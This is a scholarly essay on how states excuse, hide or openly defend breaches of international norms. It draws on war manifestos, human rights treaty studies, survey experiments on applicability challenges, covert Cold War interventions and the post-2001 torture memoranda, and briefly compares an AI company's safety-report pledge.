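European monarchs explained themselves with unusual care when they went to war. In *War Manifestos*, Hathaway, Holste and colleagues (2018) collected more than 350 documents, dating from 1492 to 1945, in which rulers and governments gave their legal reasons for war. They searched library catalogues, newspaper archives and lists of past conflicts, and drew on an earlier German study. To count as a manifesto, a document had to be public, come from a sovereign, be directed against another sovereign and serve to justify war. The main analysis covers 332 documents, made up of 264 manifestos and 68 replies by the accused state.

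Researchers read each document in its original language and recorded every reason it contained. The team met weekly to settle doubtful cases and reviewed nearly all the documents again at the end, but it did not formally test whether different readers would have coded them alike. Hathaway and colleagues think they are more likely to have missed reasons than to have recorded false ones. Many manifestos have not survived, and digitised ones are overrepresented. The most common reasons were as follows:

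| Reason for war | Documents citing it | Documents giving it as the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | 72% | 41% |
| Violation of a treaty | 51% | 12% |
| Injury to property or life | 45% | 6% |
| Balance of power | 33% | 8% |
| Inheritance rights | 28% | 13% |
| Religion | 27% | 5% |
| Trade | 21% | 4% |
| Humanitarian protection | 19% | 4% |
| Diplomatic relations | 16% | 1% |
| Unpaid debts | 5% | 0% |

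The study counts 1,374 claims in all, or 3.7 reasons per document after excluding 141 general references to the law of nations. Some of the reasons were slight. Peter the Great complained in 1700 about the prices his party paid on a visit to Riga, and Frederick III of Denmark in 1657 that Sweden had allowed the publication of libels against him.

Unlike today, a sovereign could then lawfully go to war over almost any violated right if peaceful remedies had failed. A manifesto was therefore mostly a claim to have complied with the law, and only rarely an excuse for breaking it, which weakens a sceptic's reading of the collection as five centuries of ritual. The collection does show that a duty to give reasons demands little when so many reasons are acceptable. The law also let the winner keep its gains even if its reasons were bad. The United States would have acquired California whether or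 not President Polk had a sound legal case against Mexico in 1846.

Hathaway and colleagues are more favourable to the manifestos than this suggests. They argue that having to give public reasons constrained rulers. Rulers had to put their demands in terms that the law allowed, so simply wanting a piece of land was not enough, and they risked criticism if they argued badly. They also wanted to recruit soldiers, win over allies and avoid God's punishment for an unjust war, and a weak manifesto would not have helped with any of these.

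Some exchanges of manifestos and replies ended without a war. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The United States demanded reparation, and the dispute worsened when New York tried a Canadian deputy sheriff over the incident. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, admitted a violation of American territory and regretted that nobody had apologised sooner. The American government then dropped the matter.

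However, most of the replies in the collection came before a war. In the *Caroline* case, and in a dispute over British ships that Spain had seized near Vancouver Island, the accused state apologised or paid, so neither is a case of an accuser backing down because its reasons had failed. A king who gave up a war for lack of a just cause would have had no manifesto to publish, so the collection would not include his case.

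The list of acceptable reasons for war shrank after governments renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and adopted the UN Charter in 1945. A state may now use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the consent of the state where it intervenes. Hathaway and colleagues oppose adding a humanitarian exception, partly because of what they found in the manifestos. In one, written by John Milton, Oliver Cromwell's government justified an attack on Spain's Caribbean possessions by citing Spanish cruelty to the Indians. Their position implies that limiting the permitted reasons restrains states more than requiring them to give a reason does. This fits Shannon's argument that leaders find it harder to excuse a violation when a norm has fewer exceptions.

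### Treaties that governments join and break

Human rights treaties offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare what governments promised with how they treated people. Governments often give up little by joining. Krasner reports that by September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the UN's 22 human rights instruments and East Germany had ratified 16, the same number as France and West Germany. The United States had ratified six.

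Oona Hathaway, the first author of the manifestos study, had earlier examined 166 countries over nearly forty years in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which covered five areas of human rights law, including torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better practices than those that had not, but violations were common among those that had ratified. In a later essay for general readers, Hathaway wrote that the difference was not very large, and that torture was about as bad in countries that had ratified the convention against it as in those that had not. When she controlled for other influences on human rights, ratification sometimes went with worse practices than otherwise expected. She suggested that governments get credit for the position they take by ratifying, which can reduce the pressure on them to change. This is close to Brunsson's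 idea that talk compensates for action.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result with data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. They argue that governments often ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, and that repression sometimes gets worse afterwards. But they also found that countries with more links to international civil society tended to have better practices. Their explanation is that the treaties helped make human rights a legitimate demand, which activists could then press even on governments that had ratified insincerely. They call this the paradox of empty promises.

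*International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, a later paper by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and John Meyer, starts from the finding that highly repressive states ratify human rights treaties at rates similar to those of states with good records. Ratifying such a treaty therefore seems to be much weaker evidence of a government's intentions than accepting the IMF's Article VIII was.

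These studies depend on ratings of abuses that governments try to hide. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the monitors behind the ratings had become stricter over time, so a country could improve and still get the same score. After adjusting for this, he found that respect for human rights had risen and that countries that ratified the torture convention tended to have better practices. The treaties may therefore have seemed to fail partly because reporting improved. His result weakens the claim that ratification makes things worse, though it does not show that the treaties caused the improvement.

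Beth Simmons gave the fullest reply in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She thought that averaging across all countries obscured the places where treaties worked. Stable democracies often have little left to improve, and in harsh dictatorships nobody can safely sue the government or organise against it. She expected treaties to have the largest effects in countries between these extremes, where people have both a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding. Her statistical models also accounted for governments choosing whether to ratify. For torture, she found improvement mainly in countries that had some experience of democracy but were not yet stable democracies. Timothy Meyer's *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) summarises her as finding that the effect of treaties depends on mobilised citizens and independent courts.

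The European Convention on Human Rights supports her view that enforcement matters. Individuals can bring complaints under it, and its court can issue rulings that bind governments. Krasner himself reports that the court's decisions changed detention practices in Belgium and Germany and trial procedures in Sweden. But the governments that accepted such a strong system were probably already more committed to rights, so comparing it with weaker treaties doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

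### Breaking a rule less than before

The treaty studies are mostly about how well governments behave, which is easy to confuse with whether they meet the standard. Timothy Meyer distinguishes *compliance* (meeting the standard) from *effectiveness* (his term for constraint).

Suppose the police in one country torture 60 of every 100 political prisoners, and a treaty brings the number down to 30. The country is still in flagrant breach, but the treaty has spared 30 of every 100 prisoners. A second country, where the police tortured nobody before or after the treaty, complies perfectly even though the treaty has had no effect there.

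Meyer gives several reasons to expect cases like the first. A government may join a treaty knowing it will fall short, to put pressure on its successors or on reluctant officials. Some environmental treaties penalise deliberate breaches but help states that try and fail, which gives a state a reason to improve even if it cannot fully comply. States also use violations to argue about what a rule should mean, and a state that does this still takes the rule seriously.

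Czechoslovakia shows how long such effects might take and how hard they are to prove. Its communist government ratified the UN's two main human rights covenants, which came into force there in 1976. In January 1977 a group of dissidents published Charter 77, which listed the ways the government was violating the covenants and the Helsinki accord. The government jailed several of them, including the playwright Václav Havel. At the end of 1989 the regime fell and Havel became president.

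The covenants gave the dissidents demands that the government had already endorsed, and the dissidents repeated them for more than a decade. But the Soviet Union's refusal to send troops in 1989 probably mattered more, since communist governments also fell that year in countries with weaker dissident movements. In 1986, anyone judging the covenants by the dissidents in Czechoslovak prisons would have concluded that the covenants were meaningless. By 1990 those dissidents were free, but it was still unclear how much the covenants had contributed.

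## Do good excuses reduce the punishment for breaking a rule?

Governments choose the excuse that suits the accusation, so historical cases are a poor guide to how well excuses work. A government that denies a massacre and escapes sanctions may have escaped because the evidence was weak. To avoid this problem, researchers can make up a violation, randomly assign people different excuses for it, and ask how harshly the violator should be treated. Morse and Pratt (2025) did this in *Smoke and Mirrors* with the American public and with foreign policy officials.

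### Three kinds of reply

Morse and Pratt sort the replies of accused governments into three types. A *denial* disputes the facts. In 2022 Russia said that reports of its troops torturing and executing civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, were fabricated. Denials can also be partial, as when the Bush administration blamed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on "a few bad apples".

Someone who makes an *applicability challenge* accepts the rule but says it does not cover this case. Russia made one when it called its invasion of Ukraine self-defence, and OpenAI made one when it said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". Most of the excuses that scholars cite as evidence of a norm are applicability challenges, because the speaker accepts the rule and asks for an exception.

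A *validity challenge* is a claim that the rule itself is wrong, obsolete or illegitimate, or an attack on the institution that enforces it. A government can make both kinds of challenge about the same conduct. The United States pleaded collective self-defence over Nicaragua, and later also dismissed the International Court of Justice as a "semi-legal, semi-juridical, semi-political body".

Morse and Pratt reasoned that people want to punish a government when they are certain it did what it is accused of, and when the act outrages them. They expected a denial to reduce certainty and the two kinds of challenge to reduce outrage.

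### What Americans made of them

In September 2024, Morse and Pratt had about 2,800 Americans read two stories set five years in the future, each about an unnamed foreign country. In one, news outlets reported that the country's troops might have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, the government was rounding up members of opposition groups, and dozens of people had reportedly died. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy and whether it had a history of obeying international law.

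Respondents then read the government's reply. Some read that it declined to comment, which served as the baseline. In the denial version of the invasion story, the government blamed separatists in the neighbouring state. In the validity challenge, it admitted the attack but called the traditional limits on force obsolete. In the applicability challenge, it also admitted the attack but said the country was defending itself against states that harbour terrorists.

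Some respondents who read an excuse also read a rebuttal of that excuse from a United Nations expert body. Respondents then said how certain they were that the government had committed the violation, and whether its behaviour was good or bad. They also rated four punishments: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, joint economic penalties, and material support for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the four ratings into one score.

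| Reply, compared with "no comment" | Certainty of guilt | Outrage | Willingness to punish | After a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Fell by about 0.3 on a five-point scale | No significant change | Fell by 0.16 | Effect of the excuse disappeared |
| Validity challenge | Rose | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Applicability challenge | No significant change | Fell | Fell by 0.28 | About 0.1 of the fall recovered |

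A fall of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, and a fall of 0.28 is about a third. The applicability challenge mattered more than three times as much as whether the country was a democracy, and about one and a half times as much as its record of obeying the law. The story described the record and the excuse in one sentence each, so this comparison may understate how much a real reputation matters.

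The validity challenge slightly lowered the punishment score, but a difference of that size would turn up by chance about 8% of the time if the excuse had no effect. The challenge also made people more certain of the government's guilt, presumably because the government had admitted the attack. However, the government also admitted the attack in the applicability challenge, and that did not make people more certain of its guilt.

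These results support one premise of the argument from excuses, that audiences accept only some justifications. But the audience was easy to satisfy. A claim that the neighbour harboured terrorists softened people's views of an invasion, even though the story gave no evidence for it.

### Why rebuttals only partly work

Rhetorical coercion depends on opponents who can answer an excuse, and the UN experts in the story were well placed to do so. When the government denied the invasion, the experts cited physical evidence and eyewitnesses. Respondents who read this were no more lenient than those who had read "no comment". When the government pleaded self-defence, the experts called its conduct a flagrant violation of international law that its worries about terrorism did not justify. Respondents became more willing to punish, but were still less willing than those who had read "no comment".

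Morse and Pratt offer two guesses about what causes the difference. Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on right and wrong, or people may change their minds more readily about facts, whoever is speaking. Telling some respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias did not significantly change the effect of the rebuttals, though the sample was too small to detect a slight change. Morse concludes in UC Santa Barbara's *How information disorder shapes global politics* that "trying to redefine the boundaries of the law is a pretty successful strategy".

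If that holds outside the survey, better monitoring will catch governments that lie about what they did but do less about those that admit the act and argue over the rule.

### Officials are not much harder to persuade

Diplomats and defence officials hear excuses as part of their job, so they might be less impressed by them. Morse and Pratt messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users who worked in the foreign or defence ministries of nine countries. About 440 took part, and 285 remained after the researchers removed incomplete answers and people with no record of government employment. More than half worked for the United States.

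The officials responded much as the public did. Applicability challenges clearly made them less willing to punish, but validity challenges did not. Denials also seemed to make them less willing, though that result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. UN rebuttals again cancelled the effect of denials but not that of applicability challenges.

Applicability challenges cut the punishment score given by officials from richer Western countries by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. Officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria showed no significant reaction to these challenges but did respond to denials. The differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. The response rate was 2%, so the volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that expertise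 keeps people from being swayed by a well-chosen excuse.

### Judging one's own government

*Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on voters and their own leaders, which surveyed 2,529 people in the United States in May 2020. Respondents read that an expert body had found a future American government in breach of an international agreement for sending a prisoner to a country where he was tortured, imposing forbidden tariffs, or failing to destroy a stockpile of chemical weapons.

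The government's replies differed from those in the later study because the experts had already ruled. Under *atonement*, it apologised or promised to follow the rules more closely. Under *disassociation*, it fired a low-level bureaucrat for the breach. Under *attack*, it said that American interests came first or that the experts had no authority to judge the United States. Some respondents read no reply, and others read that the experts had cleared the government.

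All three replies won the government more support than silence did, but they affected its image differently. Atonement reduced the share of people who thought another violation was likely, from over 60% to 45%. Attack made people think future violations were more likely, but their belief that the government looked after its own citizens also rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The results were similar for torture, trade and chemical weapons.

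Attack resembles a validity challenge, which did little to help the foreign governments in the later experiment. The two results are compatible because American voters may like hearing that American interests come first but have no reason to like hearing another country put its own interests first. The 2022 experiment did not test an applicability challenge, so it cannot show whether one would have worked best at home too.

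A government that defends a breach at length in public may be trying to win its supporters' approval, so its effort is not reliable evidence that it fears punishment. Morse and Pratt argue that governments sometimes pick fights over violations that most citizens would never have noticed, because the fight lets them show supporters whose side they are on. For example, when the World Trade Organization ruled for China in 2020, the Trump administration used the ruling to advertise its loyalty to American workers.

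On average, though, breaking the rule still hurt the government's standing. Its standing was highest when the experts cleared it, and no reply fully made up the difference. Morse and Pratt caution that this comparison may overstate the reward for compliance, since people might give extra credit to a government that had been wrongly accused.

### What an excuse is worth

A simple calculation shows what follows from the effort that goes into an excuse. Call the expected cost of an unexcused breach *p*, the cost of the same breach with an excuse *q*, and the cost of preparing the excuse *e*. An actor that only wants to limit the damage will prepare the excuse if

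*p − q > e*

Someone who works hard on an excuse must therefore have expected the penalty for breaking the rule without one to be at least as bad as the work. Their effort isn't evidence of the size of *q*, the penalty that remains after people have heard the excuse, and *q* largely determines whether the rule still deters people who have an excuse ready.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unexcused breach costs 10, an excused one costs 6, and the excuse costs 1 to prepare. Three governments are tempted to break the rule:

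- The first would gain 4. It complies, because even an excused breach would cost it 7 in all.
- The second would gain 8. It breaks the rule, but would have complied if it had found no excuse.
- The third would gain 12. It breaks the rule either way, and the excuse saves it 3.

Only the second and third governments offer excuses, and the effort they put into them shows that breaches are punished. But the rule stopped neither of them, and the excuse made the breach worthwhile for the second government. The rule restrained only the first government, which had nothing to explain. If excuses improved until they removed all punishment, leaving only the work of preparing them, the first government would break the rule too.

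A successful excuse thus shows that the breach would otherwise have been punished more, which is evidence that people care about the norm. It also reduces the punishment for this breach and for similar breaches by anyone who can use the same argument. In the 2025 experiment, the 0.28 drop corresponds to *p − q*, measured in attitudes. The experiment could not measure *p*, because no respondent judged a country that had done nothing wrong.

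*Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on political speech, found both effects in actual behaviour. It studied American liberals who opposed the movement to defund the police, a view that can make a liberal look racially intolerant to other liberals. They all read a criminologist's newspaper article arguing that more police officers mean less violent crime. They then chose whether to join a campaign against defunding and, if they joined, whether to post a tweet promoting it. For some, the tweet indicated that they had seen the article before joining, which suggested that the evidence had persuaded them. For the rest, it indicated that they had seen it afterwards. Both versions were true because everyone saw the article twice.

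People were 11 percentage points more likely to post the tweet that gave them an excuse. The order made no difference for the less stigmatised causes the researchers also tested. Other participants then saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a $1 bonus. 47% denied it when the tweet had no excuse, and the share was 7 points lower when it had one. In a parallel experiment, conservatives were 17 points more likely to post a call for deporting illegal immigrants when the tweet carried an excuse.

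The people behind the 11 points correspond to the second government. They wanted to break with their group's norm, held back without an excuse, and went ahead when they had one. That is fairly direct evidence that a norm can constrain people and that an excuse can free them to break it. However, the stakes were tiny, and the participants put no effort into the excuse because the researchers had written it into the tweet.

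Bursztyn and colleagues argue that an excuse works by giving the audience another explanation for the act, so it fails if nobody believes the excuse influenced the speaker. By the same reasoning, a legal opinion should protect a government better if the government obtained it before deciding on an operation than if its lawyers wrote it afterwards.

### When a rule can survive its excuses

Grossman and Van Huyck observe in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* that governments tend to default in identifiably bad times, usually on only part of the debt, and can usually borrow again soon. Greece was an exception and could not borrow again soon after its first default. In their model, lenders treat a default in bad times as excusable, almost as part of the original bargain. Governments in the model sometimes default but never simply repudiate their debts, because they would lose a reputation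 for trustworthiness that is worth more to them than the money they would save.

Here the excuse reduces the punishment for a breach, but the rule still constrains governments, because lenders can check whether times are bad and a government cannot plead hardship whenever it likes. Excuses do the most damage when any violator can use them at any time, and it is much easier to claim on demand to be fighting terrorists than to claim hardship.

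The kind of excuse also matters. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) compared disputes over six norms, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling and older norms on privateering and the slave trade. They found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, but stay robust when the dispute is only about how to apply them and does not become permanent.

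Together with the survey results, this suggests that the applicability challenge, which does the most to spare the violator, also does the least harm to the rule's standing. That may be good for the rule, but a norm is robust in this sense if people still endorse it. Krasner's rulers went on endorsing sovereignty while they violated it, so a norm could survive any number of applicability challenges and gradually stop constraining anyone. Morse and Pratt leave open whether such challenges make international law more durable or fill it with so many exceptions that it becomes unrecognisable.

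### From survey answers to real penalties

Respondents in these surveys judged invented events from a few sentences, and punishing the violator cost them nothing. Real sanctions raise prices, and exporters lose customers. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that voters weigh such costs against the risk of encouraging further bad behaviour, and lean towards compromise when the costs seem high. We therefore cannot infer from a fall of 0.28 in a survey score how many sanctions an excuse prevents, and it may prevent none if voters would have opposed sanctions anyway because of the cost.

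Surveys may also create some of the tolerance they detect. The experiments in *Breaking Bad* indicate that asking Americans to state a preference about war crimes worsens their understanding of what law and ethics require of the United States in war.

These results may not apply to AI companies. Morse and Pratt limit their theory to prominent accusations of breaking long-standing and widely accepted rules, and they expect less backlash over emerging norms. AI pledges are recent, and a missing safety report is much less shocking than an invasion. If few people would have punished OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report, its applicability challenge could not have reduced the punishment much. The people who could punish a company are also different, since they include business customers, employees and regulators. To find out how much the excuse helped, researchers would need to describe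 a missing report to these groups and vary the company's explanation, including giving none.

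## What do secrecy and open rejection of a rule show by comparison?

A government that breaks a rule can offer an excuse, hide what it did, say nothing, or announce that it no longer accepts the rule. An excuse is informative only because the government chose it over the other options, so we need some idea of what disadvantages those options would have had for the government.

In the earlier calculation, an excused breach cost *q* plus *e*, the cost of preparing the excuse. Suppose that hiding the breach costs *h*, because the secret version of the act works less well, and that exposure has a probability *r* and would cost *x*. A government does better to hide than to argue if

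*h + r × x < q + e*

In the earlier example, the government lost 7 in all from an excused breach and 10 from an unexcused one. Let *h* be 2, and let *x* be 12, since an exposed government has usually lied as well as broken the rule. With a 30% chance of exposure, hiding has an expected loss of 5.6, so the government hides. With a 60% chance, the expected loss is 9.2, so a government with a decent excuse does better to argue in public. A government without one would lose 10 from an open breach, so it should still hide.

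Secrecy suggests that somebody would object and that the government had no argument it trusted. In one respect it is better evidence than an excuse, because hiding a large operation usually takes more effort than writing a statement. But governments also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to norms.

A government's silence is harder to interpret because it may mean that nobody has asked for an explanation, that the government expects the criticism to pass, or that it thinks the rule no longer has force. Silence is most informative when a credible accuser has demanded an answer. A government that openly rejects a rule either expects little punishment or is willing to accept punishment to change the rule, and it may also be trying to please supporters at home.

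Some breaches can't be hidden. Anyone could see that GPT-4.1 had no system card, so we can't infer from OpenAI's explanation whether the company would have preferred secrecy.

### Overthrowing governments in secret

In *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) counts 66 covert and 6 overt attempts by the United States to change foreign regimes during the Cold War. Erica De Bruin, in a book review for the Modern War Institute, cites a similar tally in which fewer than 40% of the covert attempts put a new regime in power. It is puzzling that such a strong state kept choosing a method that usually failed.

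Michael Poznansky, in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), expects governments to intervene openly when they can cite a legal exemption and secretly when they can't. From 1945 the UN Charter, and then regional treaties such as the charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), made non-intervention a legal duty. He reasons that a government that openly broke this duty would lose credibility and look hypocritical.

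Poznansky's four cases fit his argument. The United States sent troops openly to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, where it could say it was rescuing American citizens and had the support of regional organisations. It had no such argument in Cuba in 1961 or in Chile between 1970 and 1973, and acted covertly in both. Responsible Statecraft's *Our covert regime change wars* (2021) points out that Poznansky picked Latin America because the United States could be expected to find the rule easiest to ignore there.

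Cuba is the best documented of these cases. President Eisenhower approved a plan to remove Fidel Castro in March 1960. De Bruin quotes him complaining that, without the OAS "and its abhorrence of intervention", he would already be thinking about building up forces at the American base at Guantánamo. The CIA's own history of the operation, Pfeiffer's *Evolution of CIA's Anti-Castro Policies, 1959-January 1961* (1979), also traces the insistence on "plausible deniability" to fear of censure by the UN or the OAS.

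Early in 1961 Thomas Mann, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, reviewed a CIA plan to land about 800 exiles in Cuba with the support of an air strike. In a top-secret paper, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs (Mann)*, he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the plan would violate the UN Charter, the OAS charter and the region's defence treaty, and advised against going ahead alone. He also looked for an excuse, writing that if other American states recognised a Cuban rebel government, support for the landing would have "at least a color of legality" and the United States could act openly.

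Mann did not write this for the public, so it is good evidence that at least one senior official saw a legal excuse as the way to move from secret to open action. But he also expected most Latin Americans to oppose the operation, and he feared protests that might bring down friendly governments.

Mann also mentions that officials had dropped the idea of stopping ships carrying arms to Cuba, partly because staff thought it "clearly illegal" and partly because allies were unlikely to cooperate. He added that it would mean a direct clash with the Soviet Union. This is close to the kind of dropped plan the argument from excuses needs, though the law was only one of several reasons. In October 1962, after Soviet nuclear missiles arrived in Cuba, President Kennedy did order a naval blockade, this time with OAS backing.

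Kennedy went ahead with the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, after scaling it down to make it harder to link to the United States. It failed within days. The non-intervention rule did not prevent the attack, but it probably affected its form. If the Americans would otherwise have sent their own troops, the rule constrained them a good deal even though they secretly broke it, and it may have helped Castro survive.

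### Other reasons for secrecy

An army may hide an operation simply to surprise the enemy. O'Rourke lists surprise among the usual reasons for acting covertly, along with saving money and lives and violating one's stated values in private. She found that in most of the American cases the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. De Bruin similarly objects that Poznansky's two overt cases were both large invasions, with 21,000 troops in the Dominican Republic and 8,000 in Grenada, so perhaps the United States acted openly there because it cared more about the result.

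Fear of a wider war can also explain secrecy. In the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air or operate anti-aircraft guns. American intelligence soon found out, but the American government also kept quiet. Goddard (2020), in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, summarises Austin Carson's argument that both sides were trying to avoid pressure from hawks to escalate. In that case, we can infer very little from the secrecy about a norm against intervening.

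These explanations make different predictions. A government that only wants surprise has to hide the time and place of its attack but can admit responsibility afterwards, while one that is protecting its reputation will keep denying its role even after the enemy knows about it. The Cuban case supports Poznansky's explanation. Newspapers had reported the plan in advance, and Kennedy went ahead anyway. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, later said that it had remained "technically deniable". While it was under way, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, denied American involvement and held up a photograph of a bomber that the CIA had disguised as Cuban. He had apparently not been told the truth, and he was badly embarrassed when the lie was exposed.

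The 2003 invasion of Iraq doesn't fit Poznansky's theory, as he acknowledges. The United States had no new authorisation from the Security Council and relied on a strained reading of older resolutions, so under his theory it should have tried to remove Saddam Hussein covertly. Counting that reading as an excuse would make the case fit, but then almost any open invasion would confirm the theory. Responsible Statecraft adds that American support for Syrian rebels was never very covert, and suggests that the United States has worried less about looking like a violator since the Cold War ended. If so, less secrecy may be a sign that a norm is losing force.

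Governments can also combine secrecy with public explanation. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) describes how a government may take public action that achieves little so that people credit that action with a result achieved covertly. Its main example is the CIA's overthrow of the Guatemalan government in 1954. The public story in such a case can be carefully prepared and still be a pretext, and we would learn this only from the archives or a leak.

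### What happens when the secret gets out

A leak should show how much a violator had to lose from exposure. Farrell and Finnemore give an example from American policy on hacking. By 2013 Washington was preparing a campaign to shame China for breaking into American computers. Experts already assumed that the United States did the same to China, but Chinese officials had avoided saying so in public. Edward Snowden's documents then showed that the Americans had hacked the Chinese military, Chinese phone companies and a leading university. China now had proof and would have looked weak if it had stayed silent. Its defence ministry accused the United States of hypocrisy, and Washington dropped the campaign.

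Farrell and Finnemore expected other countries to ignore the main American defence, that spying for national security is acceptable but stealing commercial secrets is not, but this prediction did not hold up well. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, and in September 2015 President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for its companies. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, thinks Farrell and Finnemore exaggerated the harm from the leaks, partly because American politicians can admit past errors and promise that the country will do better.

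Exposing a violation can also weaken the rule. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, consider a powerful state that enforces a rule and discovers that another state is breaking it. If the enforcer can make the violator stop, it should publicise the violation. If it can't, publicity may lead a third state to break the rule too, because that state is threatened by the violation or learns that compliance is less common than it thought. Carnegie and Carson find that American leaders hid other countries' nuclear programmes when they thought the programmes were irreversible and likely to be copied.

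Secrecy shows that a government expects others to disapprove of its breach, but not that they actually would. If many governments are hiding breaches, each may be deferring to a consensus that hardly exists, and the norm could collapse quickly once they learned of one another's breaches.

### Torture after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States kept its treatment of terrorism suspects secret and defended it in private legal arguments, then reversed the policy after it was exposed. The Convention against Torture, which 174 states have joined, bans torture without exception, even in war. The CIA nevertheless waterboarded prisoners in 2002 and 2003, a practice that most governments and lawyers regarded as torture, and held suspects in secret prisons abroad. President George W. Bush said publicly that the United States did not torture.

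The government did write a long justification but kept it secret. In August 2002 a Justice Department memorandum signed by Jay Bybee argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and mental suffering only if it lasted for months or years. Other lawyers argued that the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda.

These memoranda may not show that the international ban had force, because torture is also a crime under American law, and the people who most needed the memoranda were interrogators who might face prosecution. The excuse worked for them in 2009, when President Barack Obama's administration said that it would not prosecute officers who had relied in good faith on the Justice Department's advice.

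It failed with others. Photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison appeared in the spring of 2004, and the Bybee memorandum leaked in June. The Justice Department soon withdrew the memorandum. European governments still mostly accepted American assurances, and some had helped with the secret flights. When newspapers reported late in 2005 that there were secret prisons in eastern Europe, those governments came under pressure at home and demanded answers. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice travelled to Europe to reassure them, and the CIA reportedly closed two of the prisons in a hurry. In December Bush dropped his threat to veto Senator John McCain's proposed law against cruel treatment, but then issued a statement that seemed to reserve a national security exception.

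From 2006 the administration defended its methods more openly. Bush admitted that the CIA had used an "alternative set of procedures" and said they had saved lives. Allies became more critical. Spain stopped extraditing suspects, and the Netherlands told its soldiers in Afghanistan not to hand captives to the Americans. Both 2008 presidential candidates condemned waterboarding. On taking office in January 2009, Obama limited all interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual and ordered the secret prisons closed.

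Exposure clearly changed some conduct, but not all of it. By the government's account, waterboarding had stopped in 2003, before the photographs appeared, so the public outcry cannot have ended it. Obama also ordered the detention camp at Guantánamo closed, but it was still open when he left office.

Scholars disagreed about what the episode did to the norm. Ryder McKeown wrote in 2009 that the ban on torture was slowly dying. Vincent Keating later studied how other states had responded and found little sign that they had accepted the American arguments. Keating's evidence seems more relevant to the international norm, since one government's breach does not show that others have stopped accepting the ban.

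### An argument that other states accepted

In the same years the United States also reinterpreted the right of self-defence, and that reinterpretation succeeded. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Under the Nicaragua ruling, even arming rebels did not count as an armed attack, so it was doubtful that a state could lawfully be attacked merely for sheltering terrorists.

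The United States made much the same argument three times:

| Year | American action | How other states responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Bombed Libya after a bomb in a Berlin nightclub killed three people | France and Spain closed their airspace to the bombers; 79 states condemned the strikes in the UN General Assembly |
| 1998 | Bombed targets in Afghanistan and Sudan after attacks on two American embassies killed more than 250 people | Most allies supported the strikes or kept quiet; Russia, China and the Arab League objected |
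| 2001 | Invaded Afghanistan, whose Taliban government sheltered al-Qaeda, after the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people | NATO invoked its collective defence clause for the first time; Russia and China gave support; only a few states, including Iran, Iraq and Cuba, openly opposed the war |

The speaker and the argument stayed roughly the same while the response changed, so clever reasoning cannot explain the success. Power alone doesn't explain it either, because the same government failed to get its reading of the torture ban accepted. Stimmer (2019) argues in *Norm Contestation in International Politics* that the outcome of such disputes depends on how a state defends its reading and how its friends and rivals react.

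Several differences between the two cases probably mattered. Unlike the ban on force, the ban on torture has no exception that a government could try to widen. The attacks of 2001 also convinced many governments that they faced a common threat. Some of these governments had armed opponents of their own and could expect to use a wider right of self-defence.

The United States also asked openly for the new reading of self-defence. It presented evidence, first demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, and reported its action to the Security Council. On torture, it wanted an exception for itself and tried to keep it secret. Other states could not agree to a rule they had not seen, and once the memoranda leaked, its arguments looked like pretexts. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

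States accepted the wider right of self-defence, but within limits. When the United States told the Security Council that it might need to act against other organisations and states, even Britain would not extend the argument beyond Afghanistan.

In 1986 American bombers had to take a much longer route because they were refused airspace, whereas in 2001 Germany, Russia and Uzbekistan all helped with the war. The difference is a practical measure of how much an accepted justification helps. But there is little reason to think the United States would have left the Taliban alone if its argument had failed. The failed argument about torture was followed by more visible restraint than the successful argument for war in 2001, as we should expect if a good excuse makes it easier to go ahead.

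### Rejecting the rule openly

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found that attacks on a norm's core claims tend to damage it more than disputes about how to apply it. The torture case shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. Bush never said in public that the ban on torture was wrong, so his speeches look like ordinary disagreement about how to apply it. But the secret memoranda left so little of the ban that Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink called the policy a covert challenge to the norm's validity.

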